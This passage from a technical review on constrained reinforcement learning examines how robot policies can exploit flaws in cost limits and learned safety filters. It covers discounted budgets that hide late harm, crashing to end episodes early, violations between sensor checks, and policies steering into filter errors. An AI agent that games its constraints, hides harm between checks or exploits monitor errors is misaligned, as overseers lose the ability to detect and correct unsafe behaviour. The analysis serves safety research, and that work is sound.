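In a CMDP, the cost of an action depends only on the current state and the action itself. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) includes a rule that an agent must visit a particular corner before going to its goal. A move towards the goal breaks this rule only if the agent hasn't visited the corner yet, so a cost function based only on the agent's position and next move can't be correct both before and after the visit.

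If the designers know the rule, they can add the missing history to the state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) adds a running total of the run's cost and a flag that records whether the run has been safe so far. The delivery robot could count how often it has crossed each lawn. This is harder when nobody knows which parts of the history matter. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that the best policy may depend on the agent's entire history, which keeps growing, and describes an approximation that keeps only the most recent part. That shortened history can omit an earlier event that a harm depends on.

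Designers who can't state the rule may still recognize a harmful run. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step, to classify the run's side effects as absent, mild or severe. They used Lagrange multipliers to limit the share of runs with side effects. In one task, a heating controller aimed for about 21.75 °C in every room. The designer did not know that one was a server room, which should not stay above 21 °C for more than one step in a row. A controller trained on reward alone broke this rule every time. With the learned classifier, most training attempts produced a controller that met the target of 95% harmless runs.

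A label for a whole run doesn't show which action caused the harm. The simpler of the two methods discouraged every action in a harmful run, and it never met the target on a navigation task. The better method used a model of the environment to work out how changing each action would affect the classifier's output, so training could adjust the actions that mattered.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, removed the need for a model of the environment. Their classifier gives every step a log-probability of being safe, and the sum is the log-probability that the whole run is safe:

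log P(run is safe) = Σ log P(step t is safe | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ).

Here hₜ is a learned summary of the run before step t. The policy also receives hₜ, which helps it obey rules such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps. On simulated running and driving tasks, the policies reached the target of 90% safe runs. Low and Kumar measured safety with the true rule rather than the classifier, so this result is good evidence that the policies were not just exploiting the classifier's errors. Policies without the summary did worse on three of the tasks.

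These methods need a lot of labels. Low and colleagues used nearly 200,000 labelled runs for each of the heating and navigation tasks, and Low and Kumar used about 400,000 per task. In the later study, a script labelled the runs using the true rule. At 30 seconds per run, people would need more than 3,300 hours to label 400,000 runs. A script can replace people only if someone has already defined the harm.

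The labelled runs may also omit the harm that a constraint creates. Both studies collected runs from agents learning without a safety limit. On the residential street, such an agent would soon settle on the fast route, so few of its runs would cross a garden, and the classifier would learn little about garden damage. Even a label for a complete run misses damage that appears after the run ends, such as plants that die a week later.

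## Violations hidden by discounting, episode ends and sampling

Even if the cost function includes a harm and the sensors can detect it, the measured total can be too low because of when the harm happens. Training algorithms usually give later costs less weight and stop counting when an episode ends. They also average costs over time and read the sensors only at intervals, which can hide short violations.

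### Discounted budgets and late harm

Suppose a robot commits twenty violations in a row at the start of a run, each with a cost of 1. With γ = 0.99, their discounted total is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹ = 18.2.

If the same twenty violations start at step 300, their total is multiplied by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which reduces it to 0.89. The early violations therefore exceed a discounted budget of 1 while the late ones stay within it, although the harm is the same. All possible violations from step 459 onwards add up to less than 1, so a robot with no violations before then could hit something on every remaining step and stay within budget.

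Researchers often report a different measure from the one they train on. Ray and colleagues evaluate agents in Safety Gym by the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, while *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) defines its constraint on discounted cost. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) describes the same mismatch for rewards, where most benchmarks use undiscounted scores but most successful algorithms train on discounted ones.

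Converting between a limit on total cost per episode and a limit on discounted cost requires an assumption about when violations occur. In the speed-limit tasks that Li and colleagues used, each step above the limit costs 1 and the budget is 25 per episode. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, 25 violations have a discounted total of 2.5, so engineers might train with a discounted budget of 2.5. But a robot that obeyed the limit for the first 367 steps and broke it on the remaining 633 would also meet that budget.

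If reward and cost have the same discount, step t contributes γ^t(r − λc) to the Lagrangian, so delaying a harmful shortcut reduces its discounted cost and reward in the same proportion. The agent gains from delay when it can postpone the harm without postponing the reward. For example, if a robot has to empty a tank of dirty water once per run, doing so at step 300 instead of step 0 cuts the discounted cost by 95% and need not delay any deliveries. This incentive follows from the formula, but the evidence here does not include a trained agent that learned to postpone harm for this reason.

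Training can correct the gap if the algorithm updates λ using the undiscounted cost of recent episodes, because λ then rises until that cost meets the limit. If the update uses a discounted critic, λ can fall while late violations continue.

### Time limits and true termination

Costs incurred after an episode ends don't count at all. If a robot reaches the last step moving too fast to stop, the total doesn't include the collision that follows.

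Some episodes end because the process is over, for example when the robot has broken down. Others end at a time limit, when a real robot would carry on. A cost critic should use a different training target in each case. After a true termination there are no future costs, so the target is the last cost, c. At a time limit, the target should still be c + γQ̂(s′, a′), because there are future costs that the episode doesn't record.

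Treating a time limit as a true termination can lower the critic's estimates throughout the episode. Suppose every step costs 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true discounted future cost is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and the robot can't tell how much time is left. With 100-step episodes, one target in a hundred omits the cost of later steps. The estimate V then settles where V = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, with one 0.99 for the discount and the other for the share of targets that include later costs. This gives a V of about 5, half the true cost.

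Stopping an episode at the first violation also limits the recorded cost. If each violation costs 1, no episode can cost more than 1, and a policy that crashes in every episode meets a budget of 25. The budget then has to limit the probability of a violation, as in the work of Bharadhwaj and colleagues on catastrophic failures.

### Ending an episode to avoid further costs

An agent may also benefit from ending an episode early. Suppose λ is 4 and the robot is on a crowded street where each step earns 1 point and has an expected cost of 0.5. Each step is then worth 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so driving on for the remaining 50 steps is worth −50, ignoring discounting. A crash that has a cost of 1 and ends the episode is worth −4, so training favours crashing. Standing still at no cost would be better than either, so this problem arises only when the agent has no harmless way to wait.

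*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found this effect in a simulated pendulum-balancing task. When the controller minimized cost and episodes could end early, a new local optimum appeared in which the controller ended the episode to avoid further costs. The paper suggests adding a penalty for termination or a bonus for each step survived. The speed-limit tasks of Li and colleagues give the robot such a bonus, 1 point for each step it stays upright.

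A programming error can have a similar effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, notes that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. If the learned reward is negative elsewhere, the agent tends to end episodes early, and if it is positive, the agent tends to prolong them. Either bias can look like good performance on a task that rewards it, so the tests include one version where every step earns +1 and another where it earns −1.

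*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) may be another, more recent example. Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal without hitting two pillars. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the collision rate rose to 100%. The basic reward was the negative distance to the goal, so an early collision would have spared the arm further penalties. However, Hao describes the result as a failure to learn, and the training used penalties rather than a cost budget.

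Ending episodes early can also help. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned simulated walking tasks only when episodes ended early. The paper attributes this to the smaller range of states the agents had to explore. Early termination discourages violations when the agent expects to gain reward by continuing, but encourages them when it expects to lose reward by continuing.

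### Bursts of harm and cancelled violations

A budget on total cost doesn't limit how concentrated the harm can be. With a budget of 20, a robot may bump into things 20 times over a shift or push against the same person for 20 steps in a row. Some rules directly limit how long a condition can last. In a traffic task in *e-COP* (2024), lights may stay red for at most 5 consecutive seconds, which a limit on total red time can't express.

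Limiting the long-run average cost per step removes the preference for late harm but allows even larger bursts of violations. Over an endless run, a million violations at the start have no effect on the average. *Adaptive Policies for Sequential Sampling under Incomplete Information and a Cost Constraint* (2012) studies a policy that chooses which of several populations to sample, with a limit on the average sampling cost. In simulations, the policy broke the limit first and complied later, which let it earn more for long periods than the best average possible within the limit. The paper calls this "borrowing" and suggests requiring the average to stay within the limit at all times.

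Violations can also cancel between training episodes. One common measure adds up J_C(π_k) − d, the expected cost minus the budget, over all episodes k. If the budget is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 5 and 15, the sum is zero, although half the episodes used a policy that was over budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work that observed such oscillations in practice. A stricter measure counts only the positive violations:

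Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

Over 1,000 episodes, this example would score 2,500 instead of 0.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of safety during training, the average cost per step. A stable agent and one whose cost swings widely can have the same average. They defend the measure by arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. This is reasonable for minor bumps, where costs of 5 and 15 do as much damage as two costs of 10, but not if the designers want every training policy to stay within the limit. The swings don't increase the best achievable reward, since a steady policy could mix the two behaviours and earn the same on average. Averaging away the swings is therefore a flaw in the measurement and not, by itself, cost exploitation.

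Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, keeps every training policy within budget with high probability. Like OptPess-LP, it needs a known safe policy to start from. Its bound on lost reward grows as H^2.5, where H is the number of steps per episode, compared with H^3 for OptPess-LP. But even the stricter measure uses each policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same limitation of its own guarantee.

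### Violations between checks

A robot can also break a constraint between two sensor readings. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s across a flower bed 40 cm wide, and the system checks its position every 0.5 seconds. The robot travels 1 m between checks and spends only 0.2 seconds on the bed. If the timing is random and we treat the robot as a point, a check detects 40% of crossings. Detecting every crossing requires an interval of at most

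width/speed = 0.4/2 = 0.2 seconds.

At 4 m/s, the original checks detect only 20% of crossings. Driving faster therefore halves the measured cost and may also increase the reward. A policy that could predict the checks could avoid detection altogether.

One remedy is to check the whole path. *CollisionGAT* (2026) screens the planned moves of several agents. It labels a move as a collision if the agents would touch on the way, even if they are apart at the start and end. On a grid, this includes two agents swapping cells head-on.

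The flower-bed example is only a calculation, but *CaPtain* (2026) reports a similar effect in trained robot agents that act by writing code. The developers capped the number of requests but not the actions in each one. During reinforcement learning, the average number of movement commands per request rose from 0.69 to 1.05 when the robot completed its task, and from 0.78 to 1.39 when it did not. The developers then added a cost for each action. The extra movements weren't necessarily harmful, but a safety limit that counted requests would have had the same loophole.

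### Margins for sampled control

A safety filter that checks actions at intervals faces the same problem. The barrier function filter described earlier lets a robot's clearance shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. This keeps the clearance positive at each check but not necessarily in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, correct for this with an extra margin. For a robot with clearance h, one of their conditions becomes

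closing speed ≤ k·h/T − ½·T·η,

where T is the time between checks, k is a constant between 0 and 1, and η is a bound on how quickly the closing speed can increase.

For example, suppose the robot is h = 1 m from the boundary and the checks are T = 0.5 seconds apart, with k = 1 and η = 2 m/s². The robot may approach at 1.5 m/s. Before the next check it can travel 0.75 m at that speed and at most another 0.25 m by accelerating, so it can reach the boundary but not cross it. Without the margin, the filter would allow 2 m/s and the robot could overshoot by 25 cm.

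With this margin, the permitted closing speed in the example falls to zero at a clearance of 25 cm, so the robot may be unable to use narrow gaps. Checking twice as often reduces this distance to about 6 cm. Breeden and colleagues prove that the added term is at most half as large as in one of their other methods, which already improves on earlier work. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their new methods completed tasks that an existing method could not. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves safety between checks for constraints that can also depend on the control input. Both papers study control rules for systems with known dynamics and do not test whether a trained policy learns to exploit the intervals between checks.

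### Separate discounts for cost

Designers can count late harm more heavily by giving cost its own discount factor, γ_c, as Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, note. The price of harm at step t, relative to reward at that step, is then

λ(γ_c/γ)^t.

With γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 1, this penalty is about 20 times as high at step 300 as at the start. With the same γ and γ_c = 0.97, it falls to 13% of its initial value by step 100, which gives the agent a reason to postpone harm. When the two discounts differ, the best action can also depend on the time step, so the policy may need the time step as an input.

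A higher γ_c makes the critic harder to train. In the earlier example of repeated underestimation, increasing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the accumulated error from about 102σ to 1,029σ. Zhang and Ross say that current algorithms typically fail when the discount factor is too close to 1, and prove that a standard guarantee for policy updates becomes meaningless as it approaches 1. Their alternative, optimizing average reward directly, worked much better than the discounted version on the most difficult simulated robot tasks. Averaging cost, however, would again allow long bursts of harm.

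### Limits at every step

A budget of zero closes most of these loopholes. As *SB-TRPO* points out, if costs can't be negative, an expected discounted total of zero means that the policy almost surely never incurs a cost. This rules out late harm, bursts and cancellation, though harm after the episode or between checks can still go unrecorded. Sun and colleagues show that a limit on every step can be expressed this way by assigning a cost of 1 to each step that exceeds its limit, not discounting, and setting the total budget to zero.

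Very strict cost limits can make an agent useless. When *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gradually lowered the cost limit for CPO, the agent failed less often but became more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a total budget for quantities such as energy use, and a limit at each step for avoiding accidents.

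Another approach targets the highest cost at any step of a run. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) include the highest cost so far in the state and count only increases in that maximum. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 7. Standard methods for total costs can then limit the maximum. But the algorithm limits only its expected value, so with a limit of 5, half the runs could peak at 10 if the other half had no cost. They also say that guaranteeing safety at every step during training is impossible without prior knowledge of how the system behaves.

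### Tracking the remaining budget

Designers can instead make each run stay within its own budget by including the cost so far in the state. This prevents safe runs from compensating for harmful ones, but it makes planning harder. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the worst cases include the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with rewards as the values and costs as the weights. Discounting makes the number of possible states infinite, so the paper uses an approximation that ignores the remaining costs once their discounted total is small enough.

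*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy from a fixed dataset and gives it the remaining budget, meaning the limit minus the cost so far, as an input. The policy proposes several actions, a learned critic predicts the future cost of each, and the system takes the action with the highest expected reward among those predicted to stay within the remaining budget. On simulated robot tasks with limits on total torque, this method met the limits more reliably than earlier ones, both with and without discounting. It can also adapt to a new limit without retraining if the dataset includes runs with similar costs. But choosing the highest-reward action among those predicted to stay within the budget again favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so the method can exceed the budget even when it tracks past costs exactly.

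## Errors in learned safety filters and barrier certificates

A safety filter checks each action, so it avoids the loopholes in a limit on average or discounted cost, but it is only as reliable as the function it uses for the check. For a simple machine, engineers can derive that function from physics. For a humanoid robot, or one that relies on cameras, they usually train a neural network, which will be wrong in some states.

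### How a filter decides

A barrier filter lets h, which is positive where the robot can stay safe, shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write this rule as

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, and can brake at up to b = 2 m/s². This robot can't stop at once, so its barrier has to subtract the stopping distance from the clearance:

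h = x − v²/(2b).

At 1.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the stopping distance is 1 m, so h is 0.5. If the filter acts every 0.1 seconds with ρ = 0.8, h must be at least 0.4 after the next step. Holding the speed would reduce h to 0.3, so the filter substitutes the gentlest braking that meets the condition, about 1 m/s². If h were 0, only full braking would meet the condition.

For complicated machines, nobody knows a formula for h. One alternative is to learn a reachability value function. Let l(s) be a safety margin that is negative when state s is a failure. V(s) is then the lowest margin the robot will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible, and it satisfies

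V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. In the wall example, with clearance as the margin, V equals h. A robot can learn V by reinforcement learning, much as it learns a cost critic. The filter accepts a proposed action if the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which takes the action with the highest learned value. An error in the learned V can therefore make both the check and the fallback wrong, which may be why the camera-only filter left the pan of wax on the hot plate.

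### Errors near the boundary

Suppose the network overestimates h by 20 cm everywhere. When h is 3 m, the error makes no practical difference. Near the boundary, though, the learned value can still be positive when the true value is almost −0.2 m, and by then even full braking can't prevent a collision. The robot can hit the wall at up to √(2 × 2 × 0.2), or about 0.9 m/s. An underestimate of the same size would only make the robot stop 20 cm early.

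Safety therefore depends on whether the network overestimates the value near the boundary, where a policy that gets more reward by driving fast will spend much of its time.

### Training a policy through a filter

Designers can add a safety filter after a policy is trained or use one during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the filter as learning in a filtered environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the policy receives the reward for the action the robot takes. The learning algorithm therefore treats the filter as part of the environment.

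Training might lead a policy to exploit a learned safety filter's errors. If the filter accepts an unsafe action that earns more reward than the safe alternatives, training makes that action more frequent. For example, a warehouse robot's filter might be wrong only at one corner, which takes up 1% of the floor. Tests at random positions would seldom reveal the problem, but if cutting that corner at full speed saves time, the trained robot will do it on every trip.

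The argument depends on the same premises as the general argument about cost exploitation. It also assumes that the filter's errors persist, but designers may keep retraining the filter while the policy learns, which can correct the errors the policy finds.

Oh and colleagues proved that these problems don't occur with a perfect filter. An action is safe if the robot is guaranteed to be able to avoid failure forever afterwards. A perfect filter outputs a safe action whenever one exists, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. They showed that if a policy's reward in the filtered environment is within ε of the highest possible, then running the policy through the same filter makes it safe and keeps its reward within ε of the best safe policy's. This holds because the filter makes every policy safe, so no filtered policy can beat the best safe policy, which itself passes through unchanged.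 The result requires training to start in states where safety is possible and the filter to stay the same over time.

By the same reasoning, if a faulty filter outputs some unsafe actions, unsafe policies are available in the filtered environment, and ideal training returns the highest-reward policy whether or not it is safe. If the filter changes some safe actions, the best safe policy may no longer be available.

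Oh and colleagues tested two filters on simulated driving tasks, one that used a learned value function and one that simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, accepting the action only if the car stopped safely. The simulation-based filter had no violations in any of five training runs on either task, but it needs an accurate simulator. The learned filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two methods tested without a filter. Policies trained through the learned filter earned about as much reward as those trained through the simulation-based one on one task and less on the other, so there is no sign that they benefited from its errors.

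### Tests of attraction to filter errors

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a learned filter but states that it doesn't guarantee the deployed controller's safety, because the network only approximates a perfect filter. FAITH trains a critic to predict the worst harm that will follow an action, and a filter network to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping that prediction within the limit. The task policy learns from reward alone, with the filter applied to its actions, so its own objective doesn't discourage unsafe proposals.

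Their simplest test comes close to measuring whether training leads policies toward filter errors. A robot on a line can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units from the centre. The table shows results for policies trained through different filters. Returns closer to zero are better, and the best safe controller earns −219.4.

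| Filter during training | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH's finished filter, frozen, with a new policy | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| FAITH with a quarter of the maximum safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Barrier that ignores the acceleration limit | −187.5 | 0% |

The barrier in the last row caps the robot's speed at 3 times its distance from the limit, whether or not it can brake in time. At a distance of 0.5, it allows a speed of 1.5, but the robot needs a distance of 1.125 to stop from that speed. The policy trained through this barrier earned more than any safe policy could and crossed the limit on every run, which fits the definition of cost exploitation. A more cautious version, with a factor of 0.5 instead of 3, was safe in 99.95% of runs but earned only −241.4.

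However, the barrier was wrong over a wide area, so almost any policy seeking the reward would have run into the error. The frozen filter is a better test of whether training steers a policy toward small errors, because nobody corrected it while the new policy learned to work with it. Safety fell by only 0.02 percentage points, and on a simulated car task it stayed at 100%. Training through the filter even seemed to help, since only 97.5% of runs on the line were safe when Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards. They suggest that a policy trained this way proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the training data and make a good filter harder to learn.

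These results are evidence that training does not strongly push a policy toward a filter's small errors, at least on easy problems. The state of the robot on the line is only two numbers, so the filter's training data could cover it thoroughly. FAITH also kept a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 walking runs, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the frozen-filter test on the humanoid. A direct test would compare how often the filter misses violations in states the trained policy visits with how often it misses them in other states equally close to the boundary. Neither FAITH nor the driving study reports this comparison.

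A filter can also select unsafe actions that its critic wrongly accepts. On the car task, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search through 1,025 random actions. Of the actions the critic accepted, the search chose the one closest to the proposed action. The share of safe runs fell from 100% to 96.9%. One possible reason is that the accepted action closest to an unsafe proposal is often one the critic should have rejected.

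### Filters trained in a faulty world model

A filter can be wrong because the model it learned from is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies filters whose value function is learned from experience simulated in a world model. If the model predicts harmless outcomes for a dangerous action, the value function rates the action as safe.

In the paper's clearest example, a simulated car must steer around obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs at normal speed, and the test then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. An earlier filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of predictors and treats a state as unsafe when they disagree too much. In this test, disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold everywhere and was no higher inside the zone than outside it, so the car hit an obstacle. As with ensembles of cost critics, the predictors had learned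 from the same data and shared the same error.

Another filter, ACoFi, failed too. It compares the learned value of an action with an updated estimate after the next observation, and becomes more cautious if the first estimate was too high. But both estimates come from the same value function, so they can match while both are wrong. After the car entered the slippery zone, the measured difference between them stayed at zero for several steps.

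Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the robot then observes. Their filter converts the new camera image into the model's internal representation and measures how far it is from the predicted one. This error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter intervened in time to avoid the obstacle.

They also simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the other methods. They then made the model's time steps too long or too short, or gave it old camera images. The arm still completed the task most often with their filter, but UNISafe had fewer failures, largely because it stalled. Its predictors now disagreed so often that the fallback kept taking over. Ensemble disagreement therefore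 gave too much warning in this test, after giving too little in the car test.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Over 480 runs, it replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failing throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many throws. When the camera images were 10 steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the time available.

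The movements were recorded, so they could not adapt to the filter. The tests show how well the filter handles a faulty model, but not how well it would work against a policy trained to get past it.

### Adjusting the filter from observed errors

Cao and Bansal make their safety filter more cautious when its predictions are less accurate. They use adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping the rate of misses near a chosen target as conditions change. The filter draws a radius around each predicted state and uses the lowest safety value it can find within it, so a larger radius makes the filter more pessimistic.

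The radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors observed so far. After each step, the filter updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − miss_t),

where α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, α was 0.2 and η was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, four misses in a row bring α_t down to 0.04, which moves the radius from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 96th. A cap, set from earlier recordings, stops the filter from considering states too far from the prediction.

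The guarantee is weak over short runs. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 32% of steps in a 1,000-step run, or 47% in a 100-step run. This assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used to set the cap, which may not hold once the filter changes what the robot does. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot fails, only how often predictions are worse than expected.

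This signal doesn't capture some errors in the learned classifier that the filter uses to identify failures. If the classifier doesn't label a broken vase as a failure, the world model can still predict the broken vase perfectly, and the radius will stay small.

The gap between the measure and true safety is wider for ACoFi. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proves a long-run limit on how often the policy's actions lead to a learned value below the threshold, and counts each such step as a violation. On a simulated driving task, a filter with a fixed threshold had 140 violations in 1,000 steps. ACoFi, with a target miss rate of 0.2, had 36 and reached about as many goals. These figures do not count collisions, so a policy that exploited an overestimate in the value function could collide without adding to them.

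### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy can also learn to rely on a correct filter. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a filter that used an exact barrier based on distance. The filter removed just enough of the robot's velocity towards the nearest obstacle to meet the barrier condition. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
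|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no safety measures. This was probably because the filter had corrected the policy's dangerous proposals before they could cause a collision, so training did not discourage them. The safety penalty discouraged both proposals that broke the barrier condition and proposals that needed large corrections.

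This dependence makes filter errors more dangerous, although it is not cost exploitation, since the robot almost always succeeded while the filter was running. Suppose a filter misses 1% of unsafe proposals, independently each time. A policy that makes one unsafe proposal per run gets it past the filter in 1% of runs, while a policy that makes 50 gets at least one past the filter in about 40%. A penalty based on the filter's corrections can reduce the number of proposals the filter has to catch, but it can't discourage unsafe actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

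### What formal verification proves

Engineers can try to prove that a learned barrier has no errors, instead of testing it on examples. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, check that the region where h ≥ 0 contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave it. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into many pieces and is linear on each one. The method finds every piece that the boundary h = 0 passes through and checks that the system never moves outwards there.

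In a test on 24 trained barriers for systems with two to six dimensions, a verification method proved 17 correct and refuted the other 7, so a barrier can still be wrong after training. Verification took from 4 seconds for a two-dimensional system to almost 9 hours for a six-dimensional system and a network with only 24 hidden units.

Ren and colleagues consider systems with no free control input, so any controller must already be part of the equations. A filter needs a barrier for which, in every state of the region, some permitted action meets the condition. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify this directly in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They divide the state space into small cells, calculate upper and lower limits on the network and its slope in each cell, and split any cell where the limits are too loose to give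 an answer. The method verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. On a smaller network, it took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for a general-purpose solver. The hardest case took 36 minutes and required more than 3 million cells.

A proof of this kind rules out exploitation of the barrier, because it shows that the barrier has no errors for a policy to find. But it holds only for the equations of motion and the unsafe states that the engineers supplied. Both methods assume known dynamics, although Vertovec and colleagues' method can also use limits on how the dynamics vary, or a neural network that represents them. If it uses a network, the proof applies to the network's predictions rather than the real machine. A barrier verified for the car at normal speed could still fail in the slippery zone. Both proofs also treat motion as continuous, so a filter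 that acts at intervals needs an extra margin. The verified systems are also far smaller than a humanoid with 29 joints or a robot that works from camera images.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

When engineers cannot prove that a filter is safe, they can calibrate its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of unsafe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how many safe actions this calibration rules out. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The filter gets information about the block only from camera images, and it brakes the ball when it rejects an action.

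They compared three sources of information for the filter: the internal representation of an ordinary world model, the internal representation of a world model also trained on safety labels, and a separate network trained only on safety labels. They set each threshold to miss about 2% of unsafe actions. The goals column covers episodes in which the ball could reach the goal.

| Filter based on | Safe actions refused | Missed block collisions | Goals reached |
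|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate network reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. When Mootz and colleagues tightened the calibration by lowering the permitted miss rate to 0.2%, the filters rejected 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions.

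The main problem was that the world models mostly failed to represent the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter based on the ordinary world model never distinguished the two scenes, while the separate network did so in 86% of pairs. Refusals also had other causes, since the same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block.

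The second column of figures is the most relevant to exploitation. All three filters met the 2% target overall, but the one based on the ordinary world model missed 15% of the collisions caused by the block. A policy that gains reward by passing close to the block would face that higher miss rate. The calibration data also came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave actions chosen by a planner to future work.

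A filter that refuses safe actions can push a policy towards unsafe actions that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a robot has a safe route worth 6 points, a slower safe route worth 3, and an unsafe route worth 5 that the filter wrongly accepts. The robot takes the 6-point route if the filter allows it, so the error does no harm. But if the filter refuses that route, the unsafe one becomes the best available.

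## Constraint satisfaction after a change of environment

A proof about a learned barrier holds only for the equations of motion that engineers supplied. Similarly, training can keep a policy within its cost budget in one environment, usually a simulator, but the policy may still violate the constraint later. This can happen because the real world behaves differently from the simulator, because something disturbs the agent's observations, or because optimizing the policy leads it into situations that its cost model was not trained on.

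A constraint violation after a change of environment counts as cost exploitation only if optimising for reward favoured it. If a warehouse waxes its floor a year after training and the robot starts to skid, training cannot have selected for the skidding. Nor can it have selected for failures caused by dirt that later settles on a camera lens. But if the simulated floor always had too much grip, and the robot learned to corner at full speed because the simulator recorded no harm, the policy exploits the simulator. A policy can also exploit its cost model when the environment has not changed, if it moves into unfamiliar situations because they combine high reward with an underestimated cost.

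### How far a small transition error can move the cost

Suppose the simulator and the real world assign the same costs, but their next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation for any state and action. This means that moving at most ε of the probability between next states turns one distribution into the other. Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted future cost in the real world from state s, with discount factor γ. If each step costs between 0 and c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so moving that probability changes the average of V over next states by at most ε·c_max/(1 − γ).

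Now imagine running the policy in the simulator for the first t steps and in the real world afterwards. Increasing t by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the total cost by at most γ^(t+1)·ε·c_max/(1 − γ). Adding up these changes for every t gives

|real cost − simulated cost| ≤ γ·c_max·ε/(1 − γ)².

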